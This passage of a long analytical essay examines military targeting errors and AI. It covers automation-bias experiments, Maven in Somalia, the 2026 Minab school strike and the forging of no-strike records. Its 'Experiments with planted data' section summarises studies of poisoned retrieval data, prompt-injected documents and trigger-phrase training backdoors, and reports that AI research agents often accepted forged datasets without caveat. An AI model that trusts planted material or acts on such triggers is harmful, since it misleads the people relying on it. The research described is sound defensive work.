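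The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and it had told participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, they still reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. When it agreed and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points. This supports the concern about false agreement, since the robot's agreement contained no information about whether they were right.

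The participants were not soldiers, and the researchers stress that the task does not resemble real military procedure. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. Participants were less likely to reverse an answer when they had first identified civilians, which is mildly reassuring but would not help with a stale record, where the first identification is "military".

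Kahn and colleagues obtained much lower figures with people more like the real users. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under who had done the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

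In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. Those percentages count all such trials, including the ones where the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the chance of following it at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both groups made the opposite error far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of the trials.

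The cadets may differ from the public for reasons other than training. They did better in the practice rounds, with 77% correct against the public's 52%, although the model also adjusted for this. They had also volunteered for a little course credit, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

The two studies differ most in what participants could see. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, the cadets could see the aircraft's features and check the advice against a guide. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. An officer looking at a stale record is usually closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, because nothing on the screen contradicts the record. A recent image would bring the officer closer to the cadets' position, if the image shows what the building is for.

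The cadets' results also support showing a record's date and source. The cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or a program made little difference. If trained officers respond to information about reliability, a label such as "last checked in 2018" could change what they do.

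When a clinic is missing from the no-strike list, the error to expect is that people fail to act because the software gives no warning. Neither experiment tested for this error.

Other research suggests that experts are harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the findings of bias came from paid online workers with no stake in their tasks. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often distrusted a robot adviser's moral judgment, and none reported following it blindly. But people may not notice when they defer to a machine, and they may doubt its moral judgment while trusting its factual claims,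 such as a target record.

On this evidence, trained officers probably do not accept whatever the software proposes. But even the cadets' 8.3% would matter across thousands of targets. The cadets also had only one picture to consider and were not working in wartime.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Figures from actual wars are scarce. Airwars has counted alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after.

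| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The first three rows are Airwars' figures, as cited in Bot Mutiny, and the last is calculated from them. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people instead of 79. Roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths therefore came from the larger number of strikes and one-third from more deaths per strike. With totals this small, a few unusually deadly strikes could account for the change in deaths per strike.

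At about the same time, in March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had led US special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically" and that the military then carried out strikes it would not have made before. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that forces could attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group Al Shabab, even someone who posed no threat to the United States, and that proposed strikes needed less vetting by other agencies. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes, and the military made more use of private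 contractors.

Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The comparison also does not fully separate their effects from Maven's, because the looser rules were already in force for the last nine months of the "before" period. A better test would compare strikes made with and without the software under the same rules.

Shabibi fairly concludes that no evidence supports the claim that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures do not show that Maven caused the deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The figures also provide little evidence about stale records, because the campaign mainly targeted members of armed groups, so most mistakes were probably about who people were rather than what a building was for.

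The US military may be unable to run the better test. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. The military later admitted one civilian death, and Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the military had used it at any point in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

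Without a record of which strikes relied on AI, the military cannot calculate whether such strikes go wrong more or less often than others, and the dispute over AI's part in the Minab strike is harder to settle. Keeping such a record should be possible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which adopted Project Maven, already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence products, and the same notice could stay in the target folder until the strike.

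## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, less than two hours after US and Israeli bombs began to fall on Tehran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The strike killed about 160 people, most of them children. The US government has neither formally accepted responsibility nor published its investigation. Satellite images show how the building changed over the years, but almost everything publicly known about the error inside the US military comes from anonymous officials.

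### From naval base to school

The building once belonged to a navy base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and someone painted the walls blue and pink. The image analysis in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Nobody has established exactly when lessons began.

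Later evidence was even easier to find. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. Airwars (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found a listing for the school in a local business directory and a school website with dozens of photographs of pupils.

This is the best-supported step in the case, because several newsrooms reached the same conclusion from images that outsiders can check. The school kept some connection to the base. The Associated Press places it within the same walled compound, though fenced off, and describes it as one of more than 30 schools of that name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Local children attended too. Neither the school's location nor its ties to these families made it a military objective, since officers' children are civilians.

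The site changed again in 2022, when new walls separated what is now a clinic from the buildings around it, according to the Washington Post. A pharmacy technician from a clinic beside the school, apparently the same one, died in the strike. The old base therefore contained at least two protected sites by 2026, and a correction in 2019 might have covered only the school.

### The note of 2019

According to The Decoder's account of a report that the Los Angeles Times carried in June 2026, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. A US official separately told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery was not well enough known among the military staffs and agencies involved.

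The anonymous sources of the two news organisations agree on the analyst and the approximate date, though they may be the same people or may have read the same unreleased report. Only the Los Angeles Times reported where the note went. It is unclear which agency the analyst worked for, who else could read the note, and whether the analyst had permission to change the target record. Under the 2016 rules on target development, an analyst outside the responsible office would have had to send that office a change request. The Washington Post's source thought the responsible office was probably either the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war, or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

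According to press reports, analysts then reviewed the site several more times without updating the target database. Twenty-five Democratic senators repeated this claim in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (U.S. Senate, 2026). One of the 25, Kaine (2026), wrote in a separate letter that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Neither letter adds independent evidence, because the senators were still waiting for the investigation.

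If the claim is true, the site was checked repeatedly, which the written no-strike rules do not guarantee, and it was still struck. Reviewers may have only reread the entry and found nothing wrong with it. Or they may have looked at a recent image and still mistaken the school for a naval building, an error that more frequent reviews would not necessarily fix. The press accounts do not establish which happened.

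### An old label and new coordinates

People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told the New York Times that officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA data. The data DIA passed on labelled the school building as a military target. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) also cites two anonymous sources who said that the people who prepared the target appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence.

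These accounts agree, but they describe findings from the first two weeks. Investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command or whether DIA had newer information. Officers are supposed to check old DIA data against images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the officials could not explain why nobody had done so. The newspaper noted that Iran's navy had not been a priority for DIA, which had focused on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

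Sources also disagree about what the record called the building. One person told the Washington Post that it was an approved target identified as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but could not say whether somebody had confused the two. CNN's sources spoke of a naval base. Airwars cites an Iranian news agency that said the complex includes a workshop for furniture and household appliances, so "factory" may have been the right label for a neighbouring building.

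The two explanations would have required different corrections. If the school had its own entry as a factory, an analyst could have corrected that entry, but if it merely fell inside the old outline of the base, somebody would have had to redraw the outline. The New York Times account of a label on the building itself favours the first explanation. So does the damage. By AP's count, missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound, which suggests that planners had chosen separate aimpoints.

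### Warnings that the data was old

In a July follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported that senior commanders "bypassed warnings in critical databases" that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

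*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives a fuller account of the original CNN report. In both the old target database, MIDB, and its replacement, MARS, information on Iranian targets was marked as needing an update before use. Three sources said that Pentagon leaders had pressed junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts therefore updated the "high-level" targets first, chiefly missile launchers and aircraft that could move and threaten US forces. When the war began, many "low-level" targets, including the school, still had old information, some of it from a decade earlier.

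Giving priority to missile launchers was reasonable, but it does not explain why commanders approved the targets that analysts had not reached instead of leaving them for later. One possible reason is that President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, and Minab is close to the Strait of Hormuz.

A warning that a record is overdue for checking does not indicate that the building is a school, and commanders who saw the same warning on hundreds of records may have stopped paying attention to it. The analyst's note did identify the building as a school, but the officers who saw the warnings probably never saw the note.

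All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the Defense Department has neither confirmed nor denied it. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre in 2024, is one of the few insiders who have discussed the records under their own names. He told AP that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that Hegseth's cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating it.

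### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After the bombing of Tehran began at about 9.40 am, the staff decided to close the school and asked parents by telephone to collect their children. State media announced at 10.15 that schools across the country were closing.

Accounts of when the missiles hit differ by more than half an hour. The provincial governor said about 10.45. A teacher who survived put the first explosion at about 11.16, and one mother said the school telephoned her at 11.08 and the missile struck as her husband arrived at 11.20. A father who lost both his sons told the Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11.20 and was waiting outside when the attack began. The first social-media reports appeared shortly after 11.30, which fits the witnesses' accounts better than the governor's.

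The number of missiles is also uncertain. Airwars records at least two, a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said three, and the father heard three or four large explosions, some of which may have come from the base next door.

According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile and called their parents, and then a second missile hit the room. If so, someone might have had time to see the result of the first strike and call off the second. Later testimony makes this less likely. The calls to parents began before the first missile, and one teacher's mother told the Los Angeles Times that staff had sent pupils to the prayer room as a precaution, apparently before any missile hit the school. Survivors put the gap between explosions at a few seconds to just under a minute. That would have left no time for reassessment, so any check that could have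 saved the children would have had to come before launch.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A video released by Iran's Mehr News Agency shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base, with smoke already rising from the direction of the school. The investigative group Bellingcat confirmed the video's location. The United States was the only country in the war with Tomahawks. Specialists identified missile remnants from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, and PolitiFact notes that fragments shown by Iran's state broadcaster carried a US Defense Department code. Iran controlled the site and supplied the photographs, but anonymous accounts of the US military's own inquiry also indicate that the missiles were American.

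### Counting the dead

| Source of the figure | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | Not given | 150 students |
| Iranian officials and state media, March | 168, later at least 175 | Most of the total |
| Michigan Public, March | At least 165 | "Many" |
| Prosecutor of Minab county, 9 April | 156 | 120 students |
| Iranian state media, as cited by Cohen, July | 182 | 168 |
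| Airwars, October | 157–168 | 123–125 |

Airwars has the best figures. Its researchers identified at least 157 of the dead by name and checked the prosecutor's list against independent sources. The prosecutor's total is almost the same, though it includes a six-month-old foetus. Besides the students, he counted 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and the pharmacy technician.

The high early totals were not necessarily propaganda. The explosions left many bodies in pieces, and an Iranian parliamentary spokesman said rescuers could not at first identify about 40 percent of them. Whoever arrived at the figure of 182 probably mistook the early total of 168 for the number of children and added adults to it. Iran's prosecutor lowered the total in April, but the national football team still wore pins with the number 168 at the World Cup that summer.

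Boys studied on the school's ground floor and girls studied above them, though many reports describe it as a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead. The 25 senators wrote that, if the reports were true, the strike would be the US military's largest civilian-casualty incident since 1991, the year of the Amiriyah bombing.

### The dispute over AI's part

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used the Maven Smart System to identify the school as a target, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request a few days earlier.

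By then, officials had told the New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and other software, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. They called the mistake a common human error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same explanation from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. In their view, the base would have been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, while the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets.

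They are probably right about where the error began. If the label dates from when the building was part of the base, it is older than Project Maven, which started in 2017. But the label's age does not explain why it had not been corrected before the strike.

Other people blame speed. The Washington Post reported that during the planning, Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates for them and ranked them by importance. Three people who knew the vetting process said that older targets may not have been rechecked because the operation was so fast and large. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Cooper said that AI tools could do in seconds what once took hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

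This argument combines two causes. Software can produce more targets than people can check, and commanders can decide to skip the checks. CNN's sources described a decision to skip checks, which commanders could also have made without the software. Maven may still have contributed, because without it the military might have attacked fewer of the low-level targets on the first day. Just Security adds that such a system could have made an old label look as if analysis supported it, though in March the publication could say only that investigators were looking into this.

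Albergotti concludes almost the opposite, that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search would have turned up the school, and a program that compares old and new satellite images might have flagged the walls and entrances. The military already had such a program. According to the experts he interviewed, human reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can send a doubtful one for computer analysis. Nobody has said whether they did so for Minab.

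I find this only half convincing. An analyst had apparently found the school by 2019 without the program, and the databases had already flagged the records as old. Commanders bypassed those warnings and would have bypassed another, unless it also blocked the target or corrected the record. The argument is stronger for software that searches every intelligence tool for notes about a location, because it could have shown the analyst's note to the officers choosing targets.

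These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence cannot show how much each one contributed. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing, or letting outside investigators read,

- the history of the target record, including who first proposed the building and when, which would show whether it was an old target or one of the hundreds of locations added in the last weeks before the war;
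- Maven's log for the target, which would show whether the coordinates came from the software or from an officer, how the software ranked the building, and whether the warning about old data appeared on the user's screen;
- the reviewers' activity, meaning which images they opened and how long they spent on the target.

The case against the software would be strong if the reviewers spent twenty seconds on the building because hundreds more targets were waiting in Maven's queue, but weak if commanders had approved an old list before anyone loaded it into Maven. If officers were just as careless with old targets they processed without Maven, that would suggest the commanders' haste was to blame.

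Engineers could test Albergotti's claim by running the February version of the image-comparison program on pictures of Minab and several hundred other old targets. The other targets are essential because a program that flagged the school but also half of all genuine bases would have been of little use to already overloaded analysts.

The military may not have kept all these records, since it could not say whether AI had helped select a target it struck in Iraq in 2024.

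### The duty to verify

Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security reached a similar conclusion. It treated the failure to verify as a separate violation from the attack on a civilian building, which the US good-faith standard might excuse. Commercially available satellite images showed that the school had changed.

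The United States chose when the war began and planned it for weeks. At an hour per building, as in the earlier example, 25 analysts could have checked the first day's targets in about a week, though the real time is unknown and analysts had other work. Commanders could also have postponed the low-level targets. Since this building could not move, it is difficult to accept the defence that nobody could recheck thousands of targets at the start of a war, unless the investigation finds some urgent reason to hit this part of the base in the first hours.

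Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects is a war crime, so a failure to verify a target is not automatically one. The United States has not joined the treaty. Just Security argued that a mistake based on an old database entry fell well short of the Statute's standard if nobody in the targeting process knew about the school, and that commanders were unlikely to be liable for their subordinates' conduct unless they had been specifically warned that the classification was wrong.

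Just Security published this analysis before CNN reported the bypassed warnings. Those warnings apparently concerned the age of the data and did not identify a school, so they do not show that commanders knew the target was a school. But they make it harder to call the commanders' belief reasonable, and they could support a claim of recklessness, the standard at issue in the dispute over Kunduz. The analyst's note would matter more if prosecutors could show that somebody who approved the target had read it.

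Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that the person intended to hit a school. But with several reviews over seven years, it could be hard to attribute the failure to one person. The charge also applies only to members of the armed forces, so it would not cover a civilian official who had pressed them for targets.

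### The unpublished investigation

Trump's statements about the strike have shifted. On 7 March, he said that Iran had carried it out. Two days later he suggested, wrongly, that Iran might have Tomahawks, but said he would accept the result of the inquiry. In the summer he told reporters, "I don't think it was us". He then conceded in a July interview that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report. Hegseth has said that US forces never target civilians and that the findings will come out at the appropriate time.

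Cooper came closest of any named official to an admission, at a House hearing on 19 May. His staff had examined 39 reported incidents of harm to civilians, and he said only the Minab incident correlated with a US strike. He described the site as a girls' school "that is an active IRGC base", and did not accept responsibility. By then, satellite images had shown the fence between the school and the base for about a decade.

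Cooper also told the hearing that the investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command, was nearing its end. According to Cohen, that officer had already submitted findings in April. A US official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to look further into failures going back years. Cooper's and Cohen's statements could both be true if Central Command had sent the first version back for more work.

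By early July, Central Command had also not ordered the last of the three stages in which the US military usually assesses damage after a strike, according to CNN's sources. They said such an omission was unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. Analysts finished the first two stages, which establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did, within a week of the Minab strike. In the last stage, analysts, usually from DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence to explain what happened and how the strike affected the wider campaign.

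The US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA review and that the two could not run together. This makes some sense, since DIA would have been reviewing an error in its own data. But one of CNN's sources said both could have happened at once. The decision also had a practical drawback, because Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could not easily learn from them. The sources also suspected a political motive. A year earlier, DIA's last-stage assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost his job.

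Congress has tried several ways to get the findings. In June, senators from both parties added a clause to the annual defence bill that would limit Hegseth to 25 percent of his travel funds until he handed over this investigation and others, WOKV reported. On 13 July, the 25 Democratic senators asked for the full report, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent a repetition and a briefing, all within a week. On 24 July, Kaine sent Hegseth seven questions to answer by 14 August, including what procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, what happens to a target after they do, and why the school stayed on the list for years after the 2019 warning.

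A White House spokesperson said on 10 March that the Defense Department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until at least after the 3 November elections, although it had been almost finished for months. The department does not appear to have released the report by early December 2026, more than nine months after the strike. After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details of what had gone wrong.

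## Deliberate falsification of site records

Press accounts of the Minab strike describe an outdated record, not a forged one. A forged record would in some ways be harder to catch. A careful officer has reason to doubt a record with an old date, but a forger can supply a new date, recent photographs and a second source that agrees with the first.

### Who gains from a false record

Defenders have the simplest motive for falsifying site records. An army that registers an ammunition store as a clinic hopes that the enemy won't attack it. If the enemy finds out, the deception also endangers the real clinics on the same list, because the enemy now has a reason to doubt their records.

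One way to falsify site records is to remove a protected site from the no-strike list or mark it as military. An attacking force might do this to its own records to get approval for a strike that a lawyer would otherwise stop, or do it afterwards to make a crime look like a mistake. An insider who works for the enemy or has a grudge could do it without the commander's knowledge.

A third party may want to provoke an unlawful strike for which someone else will be blamed. An armed group could hope, for example, that a foreign air force will bomb a school and lose its allies as a result. Private feuds can also lead people to give false information. After a US-led raid on the Afghan village of Azizabad killed dozens of civilians in August 2008, villagers and Afghan officials said that a local rival had misinformed the Americans.

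Falsely labeling a site as military is more dangerous than falsely claiming that it is protected, because it can lead to a strike that kills everyone in the building. A false claim of protection usually means the attacker loses a target.

### What the law forbids

Additional Protocol I allows ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys and misleading information about troop movements, but Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A soldier commits perfidy by leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it, intending to betray that belief. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross and red crescent, even if nobody is hurt, and deliberate misuse of other protective emblems, including the blue shield for cultural property.

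Separate rules on shielding prohibit a warring party from using medical units or the presence of civilians to protect military objectives from attack. If a party does so anyway, the attacker still has its own duties to civilians.

In a well-known case of emblem misuse, Colombian soldiers posing as a humanitarian mission freed fifteen hostages from the FARC guerrillas in July 2008. President Álvaro Uribe later admitted that one of the soldiers had worn the Red Cross emblem, and apologised to the ICRC. The war was internal and so fell under Additional Protocol II, which also forbids improper use of the emblem. The deception saved lives, but it gave guerrillas a reason to distrust real Red Cross helicopters.

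In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq parked two fighter aircraft beside the ancient temple of Ur to shield them from attack, according to the US Defense Department's 1992 report to Congress. The department considered the aircraft lawful targets, but the US commander left them alone, partly out of respect for the temple and partly because they were already useless without a runway or servicing equipment. The temple's record was accurate, so no check for forged data would have stopped Iraq from exploiting it.

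These rules do not clearly cover a false database entry. Suppose an army registers an ammunition store as a clinic but displays no emblem and keeps no civilians or patients there. Article 38 and the shielding rules seem not to apply. Article 37 would apply only if somebody used the false entry to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Yet the entry is hardly a lawful ruse, since it works only because the enemy respects the protection of clinics.

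A prosecutor would have a clearer case against an insider who marked a hospital as a barracks to have it bombed. Under the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through someone else, even an innocent person. The aircrew's honest belief that they were bombing a barracks would therefore not protect the insider.

### How false information could get in

There are at least five possible routes:

- **False submissions.** Somebody sends a military or an aid agency the wrong function or location for a site. OCHA missed honest errors in its Syrian coordinates for months, so it might have missed deliberate ones too.
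- **Edited public maps.** Volunteers can change OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, and users can add places to commercial maps.
- **Fabricated images and posts.** A forger might invent a school's website, or photographs of soldiers in a hospital.
- **Intrusion.** A hacker, or an insider with a password, changes the database itself.
- **Planted text.** Somebody puts a sentence in a document or web page in the hope that a language model will treat it as a fact, or even as an instruction.

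The first three routes matter more when a military adds open sources to its records, because an outsider can create a website far more easily than an entry in a secret database. But open sources could have revealed the school in Minab. Excluding them to keep forgers out would also leave stale records in place, and the confirmed disasters so far have come from stale and incomplete records.

A military could reduce the risk by allowing an open source to put a planned strike on hold but not to designate a target on its own. Forging a website that describes a school would then only delay a strike until an analyst had checked. Without that limit, a false map label could turn a school into a target and lead to a massacre.

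### Edits to public maps in wartime

The best-documented wartime falsification of site data happened on OpenStreetMap. Grinberger and Minghini (2024), in *What happens when VGI is threatened?*, reconstructed the events from the messages of the volunteers who dealt with them. On 20 October 2023, two weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel, Israeli contributors noticed that somebody was deleting and distorting data. The edits came from three newly registered accounts and carried openly political comments. When moderators banned the accounts, new ones made tens of thousands of similar edits. Most of the data for Tel Aviv disappeared from the map. The vandals' scripts also distorted coastlines and other objects as far away as Crete and Turkey. Another user retaliated by "annexing" part of the Gaza Strip to Israel.

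One OpenStreetMap account submitted 99 batches of edits in three hours, affecting 216,722 points on the map, according to zstadler (2023) in *Limit number of edits per user and day*, a comment on the project's software page. Moderators reversed the damage. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q4 2023* credits better scripts for a faster response later in the attack. The report also lists dozens of edits in Ukraine that moderators reversed in October 2023, but it does not give the editors' motives.

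The project then limited how fast new accounts can edit. HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* puts the limit at 1,000 edits an hour on a user's first day. The limit also stopped some volunteers at humanitarian mapping events from saving the buildings they had drawn, as users complained in *The new rate limiting prevents participants to Missing Maps mapathons from saving*.

Nothing in these accounts indicates that a military used the vandalised data, and an analyst would have been unlikely to believe that Tel Aviv had vanished. A small edit is more dangerous. A user who relabels one clinic as a depot stays far below any hourly limit. The moderators' median time for a first reply to a complaint that quarter was nine hours. A program that copies the map every night could import the false label before anyone replied, and would keep it until the next copy.

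False rumours about a map can also do damage. In March 2022, social media users claimed that Russian forces were aiming air strikes using pins labelled as farms on Google Maps. Google replied that some of the pins were a year old, but it deleted all the places and other contributions users had submitted in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus since 24 February, according to Engadget's *Google disables user-submitted Maps placements in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus*. This must have removed accurate contributions along with any false ones. Ukraine's intelligence service eventually debunked the rumours, the mapping site Geoawesome reported.

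OSM Ukraine, a group of Ukrainian volunteer mappers, asked everyone to stop mapping the country because they feared Russia would use open data to plan attacks. This may have been prudent, but a map that nobody updates soon goes out of date, and an analyst who checks an old military record against it may find that both are outdated.

### Experiments with planted data

Data poisoning means planting false material in the data that an AI system learns from or reads. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, the false material was either among the documents that a language model looks up before answering or in the data used for training.

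Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) ran the largest test of the first kind in *Distributed Denial of Science*. They made false versions of genuine datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and gave them misleading descriptions. They put these on data-sharing sites, in private areas that looked public to the AI agents. Three widely used agents then researched the topics in 450 runs, with instructions that did not mention the false data.

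The agents retrieved the false data in 84% of runs. In 49.6% of runs they reached the planted conclusion without any caveat, and in only 6% did they flag the manipulation. Agents that retrieved the false data therefore accepted the conclusion about three times in five. The results ranged from 31% for OpenAI's Codex to 62% for Google's Gemini. Some agents that found both versions criticised the genuine dataset and trusted the forged one.

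In a second set of runs, the researchers asked the agents to check where each dataset came from. The agents looked for papers that cited it, signs that other people used it, odd statistics and conflicts with related data. They reached the planted conclusion in none of these 150 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The agents still used the false data in 40% of runs, though without being fully deceived. A forger who knew about the checks could fake some of the signals, such as downloads.

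Two smaller studies help explain when a single false document matters. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), researchers added one carefully written false rule to a collection of about 60. The system retrieved it for roughly 85% of prompts, but this figure doesn't show how often the model followed the rule. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) measured how often a planted instruction changed the answers of a system that classifies network traffic. When the model received one document containing the instruction alongside four clean ones, its answer changed in only 0.6% to 2.4% of cases.

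Four accurate documents can apparently outweigh one false one, but many buildings may have only one or two documents in all. A forger can also outnumber the accurate documents by writing four false web pages, which a program might count as separate sources.

Poisoning a model's training data seems a less likely way to misrepresent a particular building. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, though 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Producing gibberish is different from learning that a certain hospital is a barracks, although the researchers also made models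 switch language or comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

Only one of these experiments used military images, and its results are more reassuring. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested an attack on software that detects military vehicles. The attacker puts a distinctive patch in some training images, so that a similar patch on a real tank or building will later confuse the software. The attack worked only when the researchers had poisoned a substantial share of the images, and they doubted it was practical. However, their dataset was small.

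None of these experiments used target records or military officers. They make it plausible that planted text could mislead a system that searches the open web, especially one that does not check where its sources come from. They do not show how often this would lead to a strike, since that also depends on the people and databases involved.

### The intrusion into Cloud One

In November 2026, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform (The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026). Staff had discovered the intrusion within about the previous month, while upgrading the system. One source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators manage the whole platform. Cloud One runs scores of applications, including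 one that combines air-defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they had got or whether they had stolen anything.

A day later, an anonymous source gave the Associated Press a milder account, which appeared in ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). The source called the breach "a minor nuisance" that had affected no classified or mission-critical system, and dated it to early 2026. If both accounts are right, the hackers may have gone unnoticed for months.

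Neither account reports any effect on targeting data or mentions a no-strike list, MIDB or MARS. The case is evidence that intruders can get into an important US military platform, but not that they have changed a site record or could reach one. In response to the intrusion, the Air Force blocked updates to applications on Cloud One, so staff could not apply security fixes. If a target database were frozen in the same way during a war, analysts might be unable to correct outdated entries while investigators looked for false ones.

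### Has anyone altered a no-strike list on purpose?

The investigations and press reports on the Kabul, Kunduz, al-Jinah and Minab strikes describe errors and neglect, and none attributes a strike to a deliberately falsified entry. The closest allegation is the *Observer*'s, that NATO knowingly took the Chinese embassy in Belgrade off its list of prohibited targets. If true, this would have been a secret decision by the list's owner rather than a forgery by an outsider.

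The lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that such alterations do not happen. The lists are secret, a careful insider would try to disguise the change as a routine correction, and a military that discovered an intrusion would have good reasons not to disclose it. Doctors have suspected that attackers in Syria used the UN's list to find hospitals, but that would be misuse of true entries rather than falsification.

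### Signed entries and the digital emblem

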